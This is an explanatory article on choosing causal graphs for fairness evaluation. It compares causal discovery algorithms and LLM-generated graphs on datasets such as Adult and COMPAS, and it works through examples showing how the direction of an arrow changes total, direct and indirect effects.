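In *Constraint-Based Causal Discovery with Tiered Background Knowledge and Latent Variables*, Bang and Didelez (2025) proved that a version of FCI with tiers is sound, meaning that every claim in its output is correct if the test results and the tiers are correct. This makes it the safest of these algorithms for a dataset with as many gaps as Adult, but it may leave the most important arrows incomplete. Tiers rule out hours influencing sex, but not a hidden common cause of the two. An analyst has to add the assumption that there is none, which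 is much easier to accept for sex than for race.

### Graphs proposed by a language model

Language models are trained on a lot of text about causes and effects, so researchers have begun to ask them for causal graphs. *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study* (Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of doing this. One is to ask about each pair of variables separately. Another is to start with the variables that have no causes and ask for the effects of one variable at a time. The paper's own method is to request three full graphs, merge the two that score best on a fixed formula, and have the model edit the result. In all three, the model saw only the variables' names and descriptions, not the data.

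The fairness test used a published graph of Alzheimer's disease with 11 variables and 19 arrows. In this reference graph, sex affects the score on a cognitive test by a single path, through brain volume. The team ran each method five times. For each graph, they fitted linear equations that followed its arrows to 100 rows of simulated data. The verdict on sex was "negative" if the 95% interval for its total effect was below zero, "positive" if it was above zero, and "none" if it included zero. The reference graph gave an effect of −0.572 and a clearly negative verdict.

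The whole-graph method produced the most accurate graphs, with an average of 9.4 missing, extra or reversed arrows, compared with 13.0 for the variable-by-variable method and 17.8 for the pairwise one. But all five of its verdicts on sex were wrong, as were 12 of the 15 from all three methods combined.

In the team's logs, every first draft had at least one arrow out of sex, but only one of the fifteen drafts had the arrow to brain volume. The merging step kept an arrow out of sex in four of the five runs. The model then followed instructions to remove weakly justified arrows, and in three of those four runs it removed every arrow out of sex. Losing the arrow to brain volume lowers the accuracy score by only one out of 19, but it removes the entire effect, so a biased system would appear fair. The pairwise method tended to make the opposite error, adding a direct arrow from sex to the test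 score in four runs, and one run ended in a confident verdict with the wrong sign.

The model was the July 2024 version of GPT-4o mini, so these error rates are not evidence about current models. But the mismatch between the two kinds of accuracy does not depend on the model, since algorithms that used the data had the same problem. Of the four that Nagesh and colleagues tried, only GES kept the true path. It also found eight other routes from sex to the test score and gave the true path the wrong sign. Its verdict was right only because the errors partly cancelled out. An evaluator who chooses a discovery method by its overall accuracy should therefore also test whether it recovers the paths out of the sensitive attribute.

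A language model asked for a graph of Adult may also repeat one from its training data. Nagesh and colleagues note that two of their three test graphs are so widely reproduced that the model may have been trained on them. The same may be true of published graphs for Adult, and a model that repeats Nabi and Shpitser's arrows does not provide independent support for them. *Uncovering Bias Paths with LLM-guided Causal Discovery* (2025) adds some independent evidence by using statistical associations in the data to decide which pairs of variables to ask about first. But association does not show which way an arrow points, so such a method still depends largely on the model's training data for direction.

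### Sorting variables instead of connecting them

Plečko and Bareinboim's standard fairness model avoids many of these disputes by using a coarse graph, which only sorts variables into the sensitive attribute, confounders, mediators and the outcome. The sensitive attribute and the confounders may influence the mediators and the outcome, and the mediators may influence the outcome. Any arrows are allowed within a group, and researchers don't have to specify them.

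This saves a great many decisions. Ten variables can form about 4 × 10¹⁸ different causal graphs, while sorting the same ten into confounders and mediators takes ten choices. The sorting is enough to compute the total, direct and indirect effects, provided that no hidden common causes link the groups beyond those the model allows. With C for the confounders and W for the mediators, the natural direct effect is

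NDE = Σ_{c,w} [P(Y = 1 | A = 1, W = w, C = c) − P(Y = 1 | A = 0, W = w, C = c)] P(W = w | A = 0, C = c) P(C = c)

This is the earlier formula, calculated among people with the same confounders and then averaged over them.

For sex in Adult, education and marital status are both mediators, so the arrow on which Nabi and Shpitser differ from Johansson lies within a group and no longer matters. But the model cannot separate a path through marital status from a path through education, as Nabi and Shpitser needed to do. It also doesn't remove the problem of hidden causes. Their hidden cause of education and the job variables is harmless because it links only mediators, but their other hidden cause links marital status to income, which makes the formula for the direct effect invalid.

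The term "confounder" is also used more loosely here than usual. In *Local Causal Discovery for Structural Evidence of Direct Discrimination* (2024), the standard fairness model has a two-headed arrow between the confounders and the sensitive attribute, which stands for a possible hidden common cause. Age can therefore count as a confounder for race or sex without influencing either. The diagram omits variables judged irrelevant to the analysis, and that judgment is a causal assumption too.

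Some variables could be either mediators or confounders. Suppose race is the sensitive attribute in an invented dataset, and 90% of one racial group and 60% of the other were born in the country. Belonging to the first group raises the chance of a high income by 5 percentage points, and being born in the country raises it by 20. The gap between the groups is then 5 + 0.3 × 20 = 11 points. The same data are compatible with country of birth being a mediator or a confounder. If it is a mediator, the total effect of race is 11 points, of which 6 are indirect. If it is a confounder, the total effect is 5 points and the other 6 are not an effect of race. An analyst who studies race in Adult has to make the same choice about native country.

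Age in COMPAS is a less obvious case. In their graph for that dataset, Nabi and Shpitser treat prior convictions as a mediator between race and reoffending, and age as a background variable. Race does not change anyone's date of birth, but it could affect how old the defendants in the data are, because the dataset records people when they come before the court. If police arrest Black people at younger ages for the same conduct, part of what looks like an effect of youth is an effect of race.

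## Calculate the scores under more than one graph

When analysts disagree about the direction of an arrow, an evaluator can calculate the causal measure for each direction and see how much the result changes. In the country-of-birth example, the choice between mediator and confounder changed the total effect of race from 11 percentage points to 5. In other data, this choice can remove the effect altogether.

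### One table, two total effects

This example uses invented records from a hypothetical lender, covering 1,000 applicants from each of two religious groups. The records show each applicant's religion (A, group 1 or group 0), whether they live in the capital (C), and whether the lender approved their loan (Y).

| | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Live in the capital | 800 | 200 |
| Approved among them | 560 (70%) | 140 (70%) |
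| Live elsewhere | 200 | 800 |
| Approved among them | 40 (20%) | 160 (20%) |
| Approved in total | 600 (60%) | 300 (30%) |

The lender approves 70% of applicants from the capital and 20% of the others, whatever their religion. The parity gap between religious groups is 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30.

One analyst believes that religion influences where people live, perhaps because they move to be near a congregation. The graph is then A → C → Y, and C is a mediator. Nothing influences A, so giving everyone the religion of group 1 would produce the approval rate that group 1 already has:

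P(Y = 1 | do(A = 1)) = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60

P(Y = 1 | do(A = 0)) = 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.30

The total effect is 0.30. All of it is indirect, since religion makes no difference among people who live in the same place.

Another analyst believes that people who live in the capital tend to adopt the religion that is common there. The graph is then A ← C → Y, and C is a confounder. Changing people's religion would not move anyone, so half of the applicants would live in the capital whichever religion they had:

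P(Y = 1 | do(A = 1)) = P(Y = 1 | do(A = 0)) = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45

The total effect is zero. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) uses the term "spurious effect" for the parity gap minus the total effect, so the spurious effect here is the whole 0.30.

The same arithmetic applies to a model's predictions. A model with these approval rates would fail a test based on the total effect under the first analyst's graph and pass it under the second's. More records would not show which graph is correct, because the two graphs belong to the same equivalence class. Dates might help if they showed whether people usually moved before or after they converted.

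The direct effect is zero under both graphs only because the lender ignores religion. If the lender instead approved 90% of group 1's applicants in the capital, up from 70%, religion would add 0.2 to the approval rate there and nothing elsewhere. If C is a confounder, the direct effect is an average over all applicants, half of whom live in the capital, so it is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. If C is a mediator, the natural direct effect keeps C as it would be in group 0, where 20% live in the capital, so it is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

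Binkytė, Makhlouf and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Discovery for Fairness*, introduce their experiments with the same pair of graphs but give the same formula for the direct effect in both. The formula weights each value of C by P(c), its frequency in the whole population, which is correct only if C is a confounder. If C is a mediator, the weight should be P(c | A = 0), as in the mediation formula that *Inverse Probability Weighting-based Mediation Analysis for Microbiome Data* (2021) credits to Judea Pearl. The error may not have affected their results, because they estimated the direct effect with a software package.

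### How the experiment worked

Binkytė and colleagues used the COMPAS and Adult datasets to test how much the choice of graph matters. They took race, sex, age, prior convictions and reoffending from COMPAS. They took 32,561 records from Adult, with age, sex, education, marital status, type of employer, weekly hours and income. A longer preprint with the same title, by Binkytė-Sadauskienė, Makhlouf and colleagues (2022), gives the COMPAS sample as 5,915 Black and white defendants.

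They sorted the variables into time tiers. In COMPAS, race, sex and age come first, then prior convictions, then reoffending. In Adult, age and sex come first, then education and marital status, and then employer, hours and income together. Variables in the same tier may influence each other, so a graph may include an arrow from race to age in COMPAS, or from income to hours in Adult.

The team ran PC, GES and FCI, along with a method designed for fairness analysis, the Suppes-Bayes causal network (SBCN). Each node in an SBCN is a single value, such as "female" or "low income". The method allows an arrow from one value to another if the first does not come later and the second is more likely when the first is present. It then uses a score to choose which arrows to keep. An SBCN arrow is a weaker claim than an arrow in the other graphs, because one value can make another more probable even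 if intervening on the first would not change the second.

For each graph, the team calculated the total effect in two ways, the direct effect, and two kinds of indirect effect. They called an indirect effect "explained discrimination" if its path included at least one mediator they considered legitimate, and "indirect discrimination" if it ran only through mediators they considered unfair proxies. In COMPAS, they counted age and sex as proxies and prior convictions as legitimate. In Adult, they counted age and marital status as proxies and education as legitimate. Positive values mean a disadvantage for non-white defendants in COMPAS and for women in Adult.

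These scores describe the recorded outcomes, not a model's predictions. A positive total effect of race in the COMPAS data could come from policing, so it does not show that a court or the COMPAS tool discriminated.

Where PC, GES or FCI left lines undirected, the team tried every combination of directions except those that created a new common effect of two unconnected variables, because those graphs fall outside the equivalence class. They calculated the measures for each remaining graph and reported the range.

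### Disagreement inside one equivalence class

Binkytė and colleagues first tried the algorithms on 100,000 simulated records from a known graph with six variables and seven arrows. PC, GES and FCI all returned the correct equivalence class, with four arrows directed correctly and three undirected. LiNGAM, which assumes linear equations and non-normal noise, found all seven arrows when the noise was uniform but returned a wrong graph when it was normal. LiNGAM also needs continuous variables, so the team could not use it on COMPAS or Adult.

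On COMPAS, PC left two lines undirected, one between race and age and one between race and sex. Excluding the graph where age and sex both influence race leaves three possible graphs. When race influenced both age and sex, indirect discrimination was 0.096. Reversing only the arrow between race and age changed it to −0.064, an advantage for non-white defendants. In the remaining graph, where race influences age and sex influences race, it was −0.018. The direct effect also changed sign. According to the preprint, it was −0.012 when age and sex were both mediators and 0.067 when only age was.

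Some of these arrows make little sense, because a person's race and sex do not influence each other. The two are probably associated in COMPAS because of who gets arrested, and an arrow between them does not represent that. An evaluator who thinks that police arrest Black people at younger ages has a reason to treat age as a mediator, but no reason to treat sex as one.

On Adult, the important undirected line was between sex and age. PC and FCI also left the line between education and marital status undirected, but only an arrow from education to marital status would keep the graph in the equivalence class. So one arrow accounts for these differences:

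| Measure | Sex influences age | Age influences sex |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect, GES | 0.196 | 0.157 |
| Indirect discrimination, PC and FCI | 0.184 | −0.003 |
| Explained discrimination, GES | −0.027 | 0 |

The value of 0.196 equals the parity gap in the data, because the GES graph has no confounder when sex influences age. When age influences sex, the calculation compares men and women of the same age, which lowers the effect by 0.039.

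Neither arrow is literally true. But sex and age can be associated in Adult because of who had paid work, and the standard fairness model allows age to be a confounder without influencing sex. That favours the right-hand column. The −0.003 in that column should not count as a finding in favour of women, because even the plain parity gap has a standard error of about 0.004 with this many records. Sampling error can produce a change of sign in other studies too. *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (2026) reports a direct effect of −6.88% under one graph and 3.17% under another, neither distinguishable from zero.

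Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, report that an undirected line can also affect observational measures. They ran GES on ten columns of Adult and got two undirected lines, so the equivalence class had up to four graphs. One of the lines joined gender and occupation. For each direction of that line, they fitted linear equations, generated a new dataset and trained models without some of the features. They then measured how much the gap between men's and women's true positive rates changed.

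With an arrow from gender to occupation, leaving out hours and marital status widened the gap by 0.15, while leaving out education, relationship and age narrowed it by up to 0.13. With the arrow reversed, leaving out features narrowed the gap in every case. This difference must have come from the fitted equations or random variation in the generated data, not from the arrow's direction alone. Graphs in one equivalence class can generate the same data, and an observational measure would then be the same for both. A tier for sex would also have ruled out the reversed arrow.

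### Disagreement between algorithms

Analysts who agree that age is a confounder in Adult would still get different results from different algorithms. The PC and FCI graphs give indirect discrimination of −0.003 and explained discrimination of 0.132. The GES graph gives indirect discrimination of 0.119 and explained discrimination of zero. The effects are of similar size, but an analyst using the PC or FCI graph would call nearly all of the effect legitimate, while one using the GES graph would call all of it discrimination.

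The reason is that the PC and FCI graphs have an arrow from sex to education and the GES graph does not. In the PC and FCI graphs, sex can influence income through education, through marital status, or through education and then marital status. The two paths that include education count as "explained". In the GES graph, sex can influence income only through marital status, which the team considered a proxy.

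The GES figures also have a problem. If the path through marital status is the only one from sex to income, its effect should equal the total effect, but the paper reports 0.119 for the path and 0.157 for the total. Either the graph lacks a path that the data contain, or the two estimates came from different fitted models.

On COMPAS, the lowest total effect, 0.050, came from FCI's graph, in which age and sex both influence race. PC and GES could not produce this value because a graph with two arrows into race would fall outside their equivalence classes. Their highest total effect was 0.125, which equals the parity gap. The range in total effect therefore comes from a difference between algorithms, while indirect discrimination changed from 0.096 to −0.064 within PC's equivalence class. Better background knowledge about age might settle the indirect discrimination score, but to settle the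 total effect, an analyst would also have to examine the algorithms' assumptions and the results of their independence tests.

The algorithms also gave different results for direct effects. PC and FCI put a direct arrow from race to reoffending, while GES and SBCN did not. For Adult, only SBCN put a direct arrow from sex to income, so the direct effect was zero in the other three graphs. This matters to Binkytė and colleagues because they consider direct effects always unfair.

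But the result for Adult depends on how the researchers ran the algorithms. PC and GES both found a direct arrow from sex to income when Zanna and colleagues ran them on more columns, including race and relationship. So if a paper reports only "PC on Adult", readers can't tell whether its graph includes that arrow, which is the most disputed one.

A missing arrow is also weak evidence that there is no direct effect. *Uncovering Bias Paths with LLM-guided Causal Discovery* describes a test on artificial data modelled on Adult, with direct arrows from sex and race to income built in. PC and GES missed both arrows. The test was hard because the direct arrows carried only about 7% of the sensitive attributes' total effect and the data included added noise, wrong labels and a hidden common cause. But weak direct effects and noisy records are also likely in real data.

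### The sign survives, but the division into paths does not

Every graph for COMPAS gave a positive total effect of race, and every graph for Adult gave a positive total effect of sex. An evaluator could therefore report a disadvantage for non-white defendants and for women without choosing among these graphs. The size of these effects is less certain. For example, if a regulator tolerated total effects of up to 0.1, COMPAS would pass with FCI's graph and fail with the PC graph in which age and sex are mediators.

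The tiers partly explain why the sign was so stable. In Adult, they prevented education, marital status and the job variables from influencing sex, so age was the only recorded variable that could be a confounder. In COMPAS, only age and sex could be confounders. Comparing people of the same age removes some of the parity gap, but in Adult most of it remains. In the lender's records, living in the capital could be a confounder and accounted for the entire gap. The tiers are reasonable for sex, but for race a hidden common cause such as ancestry could still affect the result. The four algorithms' agreement on the sign does not rule that out.

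Binkytė-Sadauskienė and colleagues explain why the total effect can be correct even when the graph is wrong. If there is no confounder, the total effect equals the parity gap, and errors about mediators do not change it. For example, they estimated the effect of race on violent crime in a dataset of 1,994 American communities. LiNGAM found only a direct path, while the other algorithms found at least seven paths. LiNGAM's total effect was still close to those from the other algorithms, which ranged from 0.303 to 0.394 depending on whether age was a confounder or a mediator. But LiNGAM attributed the whole effect to the direct path, which Binkytė-Sadauskienė and colleagues considered wrong.

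A Dutch census dataset of 60,420 people showed a similar pattern. The total effect of sex on occupation was a disadvantage of about 0.3 for women under every graph, but PC and FCI allowed 17 causal paths between the two variables and GES allowed four.

On German Credit, the sign of the effect differed between graphs. PC gave a total effect of sex on default of 0.021 or 0.074, depending on the direction of the arrow between sex and age. GES found no path from sex to default, so all its effects were zero. The dataset has only 1,000 records, which makes weak arrows easy to miss. Its codes also do not reliably identify sex, so it is unclear what any of these numbers measure.

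Total effects can also vary widely on Adult if the graphs differ enough. *Fairness-Driven LLM-based Causal Discovery with Active Learning and Dynamic Scoring* (2025) compares five methods, but it combines the effects of sex, age and race on income, so its figures can't be compared with the 0.157 and 0.196 for sex alone.

| Method | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
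| PC | 0.1989 | 0.1872 | 0.3861 |
| GES | 0.2066 | 0.0075 | 0.2142 |
| Language model, asked about each pair | 0.2436 | 0.1457 | 0.3892 |
| Language model, asked variable by variable | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Language model with statistical guidance | 0.0077 | 0 | 0.0077 |

PC and GES gave similar direct effects, but PC's indirect effect was 25 times as large as GES's. The two smallest total effects are hard to believe because men in Adult are 19.6 percentage points more likely than women to have a high income. If sex had almost no effect on income, that gap would have to come from common causes of sex and income, which are rare, or from the rules for choosing records. An evaluator can use the parity gap to reject a graph that leaves out nearly every path from sex, but not to choose among graphs that divide the same gap between different paths.

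Classing mediators as legitimate or not can affect the scores even more than the choice of graph. In the preprint's analysis of 506 areas of Boston, the algorithms found between two and 13 causal paths from the share of Black residents to house prices. Indirect discrimination was zero under every graph because the researchers had classed all the mediators, including crime and distance from jobs, as legitimate.

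## Compare the methods, and see which conclusions fail

Binkytė and colleagues calculated causal measures for recorded outcomes. An evaluator comparing fairness methods calculates them for the models' predictions instead, and the choice of graph can change which method ranks first.

### A ranking that depends on one arrow

In the hypothetical lender's records, 80% of religious group 1 and 20% of group 0 live in the capital, and the lender approves 70% of applicants there and 20% elsewhere. Suppose two models each give applicants a probability of approval, where C is 1 for people in the capital and A is 1 for group 1:

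- Model 1: 0.2 + 0.5C
- Model 2: 0.35 + 0.5C − 0.3A

Model 1 reproduces the lender's approval rates and does not use religion. Model 2 gives members of group 1 a score 0.3 lower than it gives members of group 0 who live in the same place, so both groups average 0.45.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.185 | 0.2075 |
| Parity gap | 0.30 | 0 |
| Gap in true positive rates | 0.23 | −0.07 |
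| Total effect if C is a mediator | 0.30 | 0 |
| Total effect if C is a confounder | 0 | −0.30 |

The total effects come from the same calculations as those for the lender's own decisions. If C is a confounder, for example, half of the applicants would live in the capital whether all or none of them belonged to group 1. Model 2 would therefore approve 0.35 + 0.25 − 0.3 = 30% of applicants if all of them belonged to group 1, and 60% if none did.

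An analyst who thinks that religion influences where people live would rank model 2 first. One who thinks that living in the capital influences religion would rank model 1 first and conclude that model 2 discriminates against group 1. The records fit both views equally well.

A single causal method could have produced both models. If the method searches for the predictor with the lowest squared error among those whose total effect is zero, it returns model 2 with the mediator graph and model 1 with the confounder graph. Each model scores perfectly on the graph used to produce it and misses by 0.30 on the other. A perfect score shows that the model has zero total effect under the assumed graph, but it isn't evidence that the graph is correct.

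Some causal measures rank the models the same way under both graphs. The direct effect of religion is 0 for model 1 and −0.30 for model 2 in either case, because religion enters model 2 only as a fixed deduction. An evaluator who cares only about direct effects can therefore prefer model 1 without deciding which way the arrow points.

### When a method has the scoring graph

The reference graph is the graph that evaluators treat as true when they score methods. A fair comparison gives it to every causal method or to none.

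Islam, Fariha and colleagues (2021), in *Through the Data Management Lens*, ran one of the broadest comparisons of causal and observational methods. They tested 18 variants of 13 methods on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, and three more variants in an appendix. Of these 21 variants, four target causal measures. The researchers scored all 21 on four measures that need no graph and on the total effect, for which they took one graph per dataset from earlier papers. They described these graphs as "well accepted".

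Two of the causal variants use a graph to change the outcomes in the training data before training. Islam and colleagues took the graphs for this step from the same set, and one of the three papers they cite for the graphs also proposed the two variants. This gives the two variants an advantage unrelated to what really influences income.

On Adult, they did not achieve the lowest total effect despite this advantage. In the cross-validated results, an ordinary logistic regression had a total effect of 0.16. The two variants with the graph reduced it to 0.09 and 0.13, and the other two causal variants reduced it to 0.10. Of the 17 observational variants, 11 got below 0.09. One of these, which minimizes the parity gap within a limit on lost accuracy, reached 0.02 with 82% accuracy, the same accuracy as the best causal variant.

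Islam and colleagues nevertheless conclude that observational methods often make the total effect worse. In their cross-validated results, two of the 17 observational variants did so on Adult, one on COMPAS and nine on German Credit. So the conclusion depends mainly on German Credit, where the column for sex is unreliable.

The total effect is also the wrong target for some of the causal methods. Two of the variants remove only the influence of attributes the analyst marked as inadmissible, which here were race, gender, and marital or relationship status. They deliberately allow effects through education and occupation, but using the total effect as the measure treats these as unfairness. Even people who accept the same graph must therefore agree on which paths are acceptable before they can use a common causal measure.

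Some of the scores are also hard to reconcile with the predictions. One observational variant reweights the training data so that sex and income are independent. Its precision and recall imply that it predicted high incomes for about 8% of people, with a gap of about two percentage points between men and women. Its reported total effect is 0.14. That would require the model to predict high incomes for at least 14% of people if everyone were the same sex, but it actually did so for no more than about 9% of either sex. Very strong confounding could produce this, but an error in the estimate seems more likely. The total-effect scores are therefore weak evidence for either family of methods.

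### Methods that need no graph from the user

*FairPFN* (Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that takes only a dataset and the name of the sensitive attribute. The researchers generated about 1.5 million artificial causal models and produced a dataset from each. They then cut the arrows leading out of the sensitive attribute in each model and generated the outcomes again to get fair versions. They trained a neural network to predict the fair outcomes from the original data. The network can make predictions on a new dataset without further training.

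The training data contain a causal assumption, even though the user does not supply a graph. In every artificial model, the sensitive attribute has two values and no causes, so it has no confounders. Robertson and colleagues report that the network behaves like an ordinary classifier when the attribute has causes.

No method of this kind could solve the lender's problem. The records are the same whether C is a mediator or a confounder, so a method that uses only the records makes the same predictions in both cases. Some predictors have a total effect of zero under both graphs, but the most accurate of them gives every applicant a score of 0.45.

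Robertson and colleagues still needed graphs to score their method. They tested it on Adult and on the law school data, with race as the sensitive attribute. They wrote that both datasets have "established" causal graphs, but described the graphs as "assumed" in the caption. They explain in the appendix that the law school graph is the one by Kusner and colleagues with two more arrows, from college grades to admission test scores and from test scores to first-year grades, which they justify by the order of events. For Adult, they state in a footnote that the causal model is widely accepted and cite an earlier study that used the dataset.

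The two new arrows are plausible, but having to add them suggests that the law school graph was not firmly established. They leave the total effect of race unchanged, because race has no causes in either version. But they affect counterfactual fairness, because a student's noise term for the test is now the part of the score that race, sex and college grades do not explain.

The team generated counterfactual people by fitting equations to the law school graph, using software that chose a model for each variable automatically. On both datasets, the average effect of race on the network's predictions was below 0.01. Changing a person's race changed the prediction by less than 0.05 for every law student. According to the main text, it changed the prediction by less than 0.2 for everyone in Adult, but a caption in the appendix gives a maximum of 0.75.

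The comparison also included a method based on the work of Kusner and colleagues, which used noise terms from the fitted causal model used for scoring. The new method did not have this information, which makes its good results more impressive. But the new method's training data and the scoring both treat race as having no causes, so the evaluation cannot show what would happen if ancestry influenced both race and country of birth in the Adult dataset.

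The network had a smaller parity gap than an observational method designed to reduce that gap, and this result does not depend on a causal graph. But it adds little to the causal result, because the total effect and the parity gap are the same quantity when race has no causes.

### A bad method or a wrong graph

A causal method may score badly because it failed to remove an effect, or because it removed the effect correctly according to a different graph. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (Chikahara, 2026) illustrates how hard it is to tell these two cases apart on real data.

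The paper's method, C-IFair, aims to keep the distribution of predictions the same under any intervention on the sensitive attributes. An analyst first sorts the columns into clusters, and an algorithm infers which arrows between clusters are compatible with the data. The direction of some arrows remains unclear, so the method lists several sets of clusters that might contain the confounders. It then trains a model with a penalty for the largest difference in predictions found using any of these sets.

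Chikahara tested the method on Adult, German Credit and OULAD, a dataset of students at the Open University. He says their true graphs are unknown and takes a reference graph for each from earlier work, which used expert knowledge or causal discovery. The unfairness score is a distance between distributions of predictions, and is zero when they are identical.

| Results on Adult | Ranking accuracy | Unfairness |
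|---|---|---|
| All features, no fairness constraint | 0.874 | 0.030 |
| C-IFair | 0.829 | 0.014 |
| Rival that uses GES | 0.812 | 0.015 |
| Rival that uses PC | 0.764 | 0.015 |
| "Oracle" | 0.709 | 0.000 |

Ranking accuracy is the probability that a model ranks a random high-income person above a random low-income one, so guessing scores 0.5. C-IFair's unfairness is 0.001 lower than its rivals', which means little because the standard deviation of its score over 20 random seeds was 0.010. Its advantage is larger on German Credit, where it scored 0.065 and the closest rival scored 0.082.

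The "oracle" model uses only variables that the sensitive attributes do not influence. With artificial data, Chikahara could choose these variables from the true graph. For Adult, he had to use the borrowed graph both to choose them and to calculate the unfairness score. The score was therefore guaranteed to be zero, as it would have been with any other reference graph.

None of the other three methods had the reference graph, which makes comparing them fairer than if some did. But one rival used the discovery algorithm GES, another used PC, and C-IFair used an algorithm for clusters. PC and GES find different graphs on Adult, so a difference between the two rivals could come from the algorithm, the way each method enforces fairness, or the reference graph. An evaluator could test whether the algorithm is responsible by running both rivals with the same inferred graph. Testing whether the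 reference graph is responsible would require knowing the true graph.

None of Chikahara's baselines enforces an observational measure such as demographic parity or equalized odds, so his results do not show whether C-IFair is fairer than an observational method, even when fairness is measured using the borrowed graphs.

### Results that cannot be pooled

A reader might combine several evaluations on Adult to try to find out which kind of method usually does best. *CausalFairnessInAction*, a 2025 workshop paper by Mahajan, describes an open-source package from Amazon for calculating causal measures. Users choose the graph by supplying lists of mediators and confounders, or a full graph for counterfactual fairness. Mahajan says explicitly that the package does not solve the problem of choosing a graph.

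Both Mahajan and Islam and colleagues trained a logistic regression on Adult and measured the effect of sex on its predictions:

| | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| Islam and colleagues | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Mahajan | 0.165 | 0.039 |

According to Islam and colleagues, most of the effect of sex passes through attributes such as education, occupation and weekly hours. According to Mahajan, who names only years of education and occupation as mediators, about four fifths of it is direct. Sex helps to predict both hours and marital status, so a model without them would probably give more weight to sex itself. Both results could therefore be correct for their own models, but averaging them would not produce a better estimate.

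The evaluations also differ in the sensitive attribute and the measure:

| | Sensitive attribute in Adult | Causal measure |
|---|---|---|
| Islam and colleagues | Sex | Total, direct and indirect effects |
| Robertson and colleagues | Race | Average effect and changes in individual predictions |
| Mahajan | Sex, and sex combined with race | Direct, indirect and spurious effects, and changes in individual predictions |
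| Chikahara | Sex and race together | Distance between distributions of predictions |

Chikahara's score of 0.014 and the average effect of less than 0.01 in Robertson and colleagues' paper are on different scales and concern different attributes, although they look similar. Papers can also code the same column differently. Islam and colleagues compared Black defendants in COMPAS with everyone else, while Binkytė and colleagues' sample contained only Black and white defendants.

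Mahajan's graph for Adult has an implausible arrow from country of residence to gender, which she included to replicate an earlier paper. The arrow did no visible harm, since the spurious effect was zero. The equivalent choice matters in her analysis of COMPAS, where the model predicted reoffending 32.6 percentage points more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Mahajan treats age and gender as confounders and attributes 10.1 of those points to them. An analyst who treated them as mediators would count all 32.6 points as an effect of race.

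Mahajan acknowledges that competing graphs cannot be ruled out, so people can disagree about whether the conclusions are valid. She still concludes that the Adult model must eliminate a difference of at least 16.5 points, because that part is direct discrimination. An engineer using Islam and colleagues' figures would set a target of 5 points.

Two results for the law school data conflict, even though they come from the same package and the same list of mediators. The model's average predicted grade was 0.978 higher for white students than for Black students, and Mahajan attributes the whole gap to direct and indirect effects of race. But she calls the model counterfactually fair because changing a Black student's race changed the prediction by only 0.001. Fairness can differ between groups and individuals, as she concludes, but without confounders the individual changes among Black students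 should average 0.978. The package estimates group effects from conditional probabilities and individual changes from a fitted structural causal model, so the two estimates can disagree, and at least one is probably wrong.

### What fairness costs in accuracy

Evaluators often want to know how much accuracy they must give up for a fairer model. They can easily measure the loss of accuracy, but the gain in fairness depends on which causal graph they assume.

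Replacing model 1 with model 2 in the lender's data raises the mean squared error by 0.0225. If C is a mediator, that is the smallest increase that can remove a total effect of 0.30. If C is a confounder, the most accurate model already has no total effect, so the replacement would introduce discrimination as well as raise the error. Getting a total effect of zero under both graphs would require giving everyone the same score, which would raise the error by 0.0625.

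The "oracle" in Chikahara's tests removed from the model every variable that the reference graph places under the influence of a sensitive attribute. On two real datasets, ranking accuracy fell from 0.874 to 0.709 (Adult) and from 0.762 to 0.582 (German Credit). If the graphs had fewer arrows out of sex and race, the model could have kept more variables and might have lost less accuracy. The losses therefore reflect the borrowed graphs as much as the conflict between fairness and accuracy.

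### Comparisons that need no graph

Anyone can still compare two methods on accuracy and observational measures if both use the same records, columns and outcome. Islam and colleagues tested the equalized-odds method of Hardt and colleagues. In the cross-validated results on Adult, its accuracy was 78%, compared with 84% for logistic regression. The method is meant to equalize true and false positive rates, but the gap in true positive rates was 0.10 with it and 0.09 without it. The gap in true negative rates fell only from 0.08 to 0.07. This is too little improvement to justify losing six points of accuracy, whatever the causes of income are. The implementation may be at fault, so the result does not refute the theory behind the method.

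Changing the entry for sex and counting the changed predictions does not require a graph either. With the method of Hardt and colleagues, 35% of predictions on Adult changed, compared with 7% for logistic regression and between 1% and 14% for the four causal variants. Models that ignore the sex column pass this test automatically, even if they rely on close substitutes such as the relationship column.

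Evaluators can also measure stability without a graph. Islam and colleagues trained each method on ten random samples of Adult and found that most results varied little. They also deliberately corrupted the COMPAS training data, for example by swapping age and prior convictions for half of the Black defendants and a tenth of the others. Accuracy usually fell by 5 to 10 percentage points for methods that change the training data or the training procedure. Methods that only adjust a finished model's predictions were less sensitive to errors in the features but generally less accurate to begin with.

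All four causal variants took much longer to run than the simplest observational methods that also change the training data. For several methods, running time appeared to grow exponentially with the number of columns. If a method has to learn its own graph, an evaluator should include the time this takes in the method's running time.

### Are observational measures enough?

An evaluator can reasonably do without causal measures if the question is only about rates. For example, a regulator who requires equal approval rates can check them directly, and model 2 passes regardless of the causal graph.

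It is not enough to show whether a model treats people differently because of their group. Hardt and colleagues made this point about their own criterion with the profiling and wealth scenarios, and they wrote equations for both. The group A and the outcome Y are each 1 or −1, where Y = 1 means that a borrower repays.

In the profiling scenario, the log-odds of repayment are 2A, so 88% of one group and 12% of the other repay. A feature X, such as a borrower's financial activity, equals Y plus standard normal noise. The most accurate score is A + X, which gives one group a bonus. The best score that satisfies equalized odds is X alone.

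In the wealth scenario, repayment depends only on wealth W, with log-odds 2W. Within each group, W has the same distribution as A + X in the profiling scenario. The most accurate score is W, which does not use the group. The best score that satisfies equalized odds is W − A.

The data cannot separate the scenarios because people with the same score have the same chance of repaying in both, and each group's distribution of scores is the same in both. In the profiling scenario, knowing the group contributes 2A to the log-odds of repayment and knowing X contributes 2X, so the total is twice the score A + X. In the wealth scenario, the log-odds are also twice the score, which is W.

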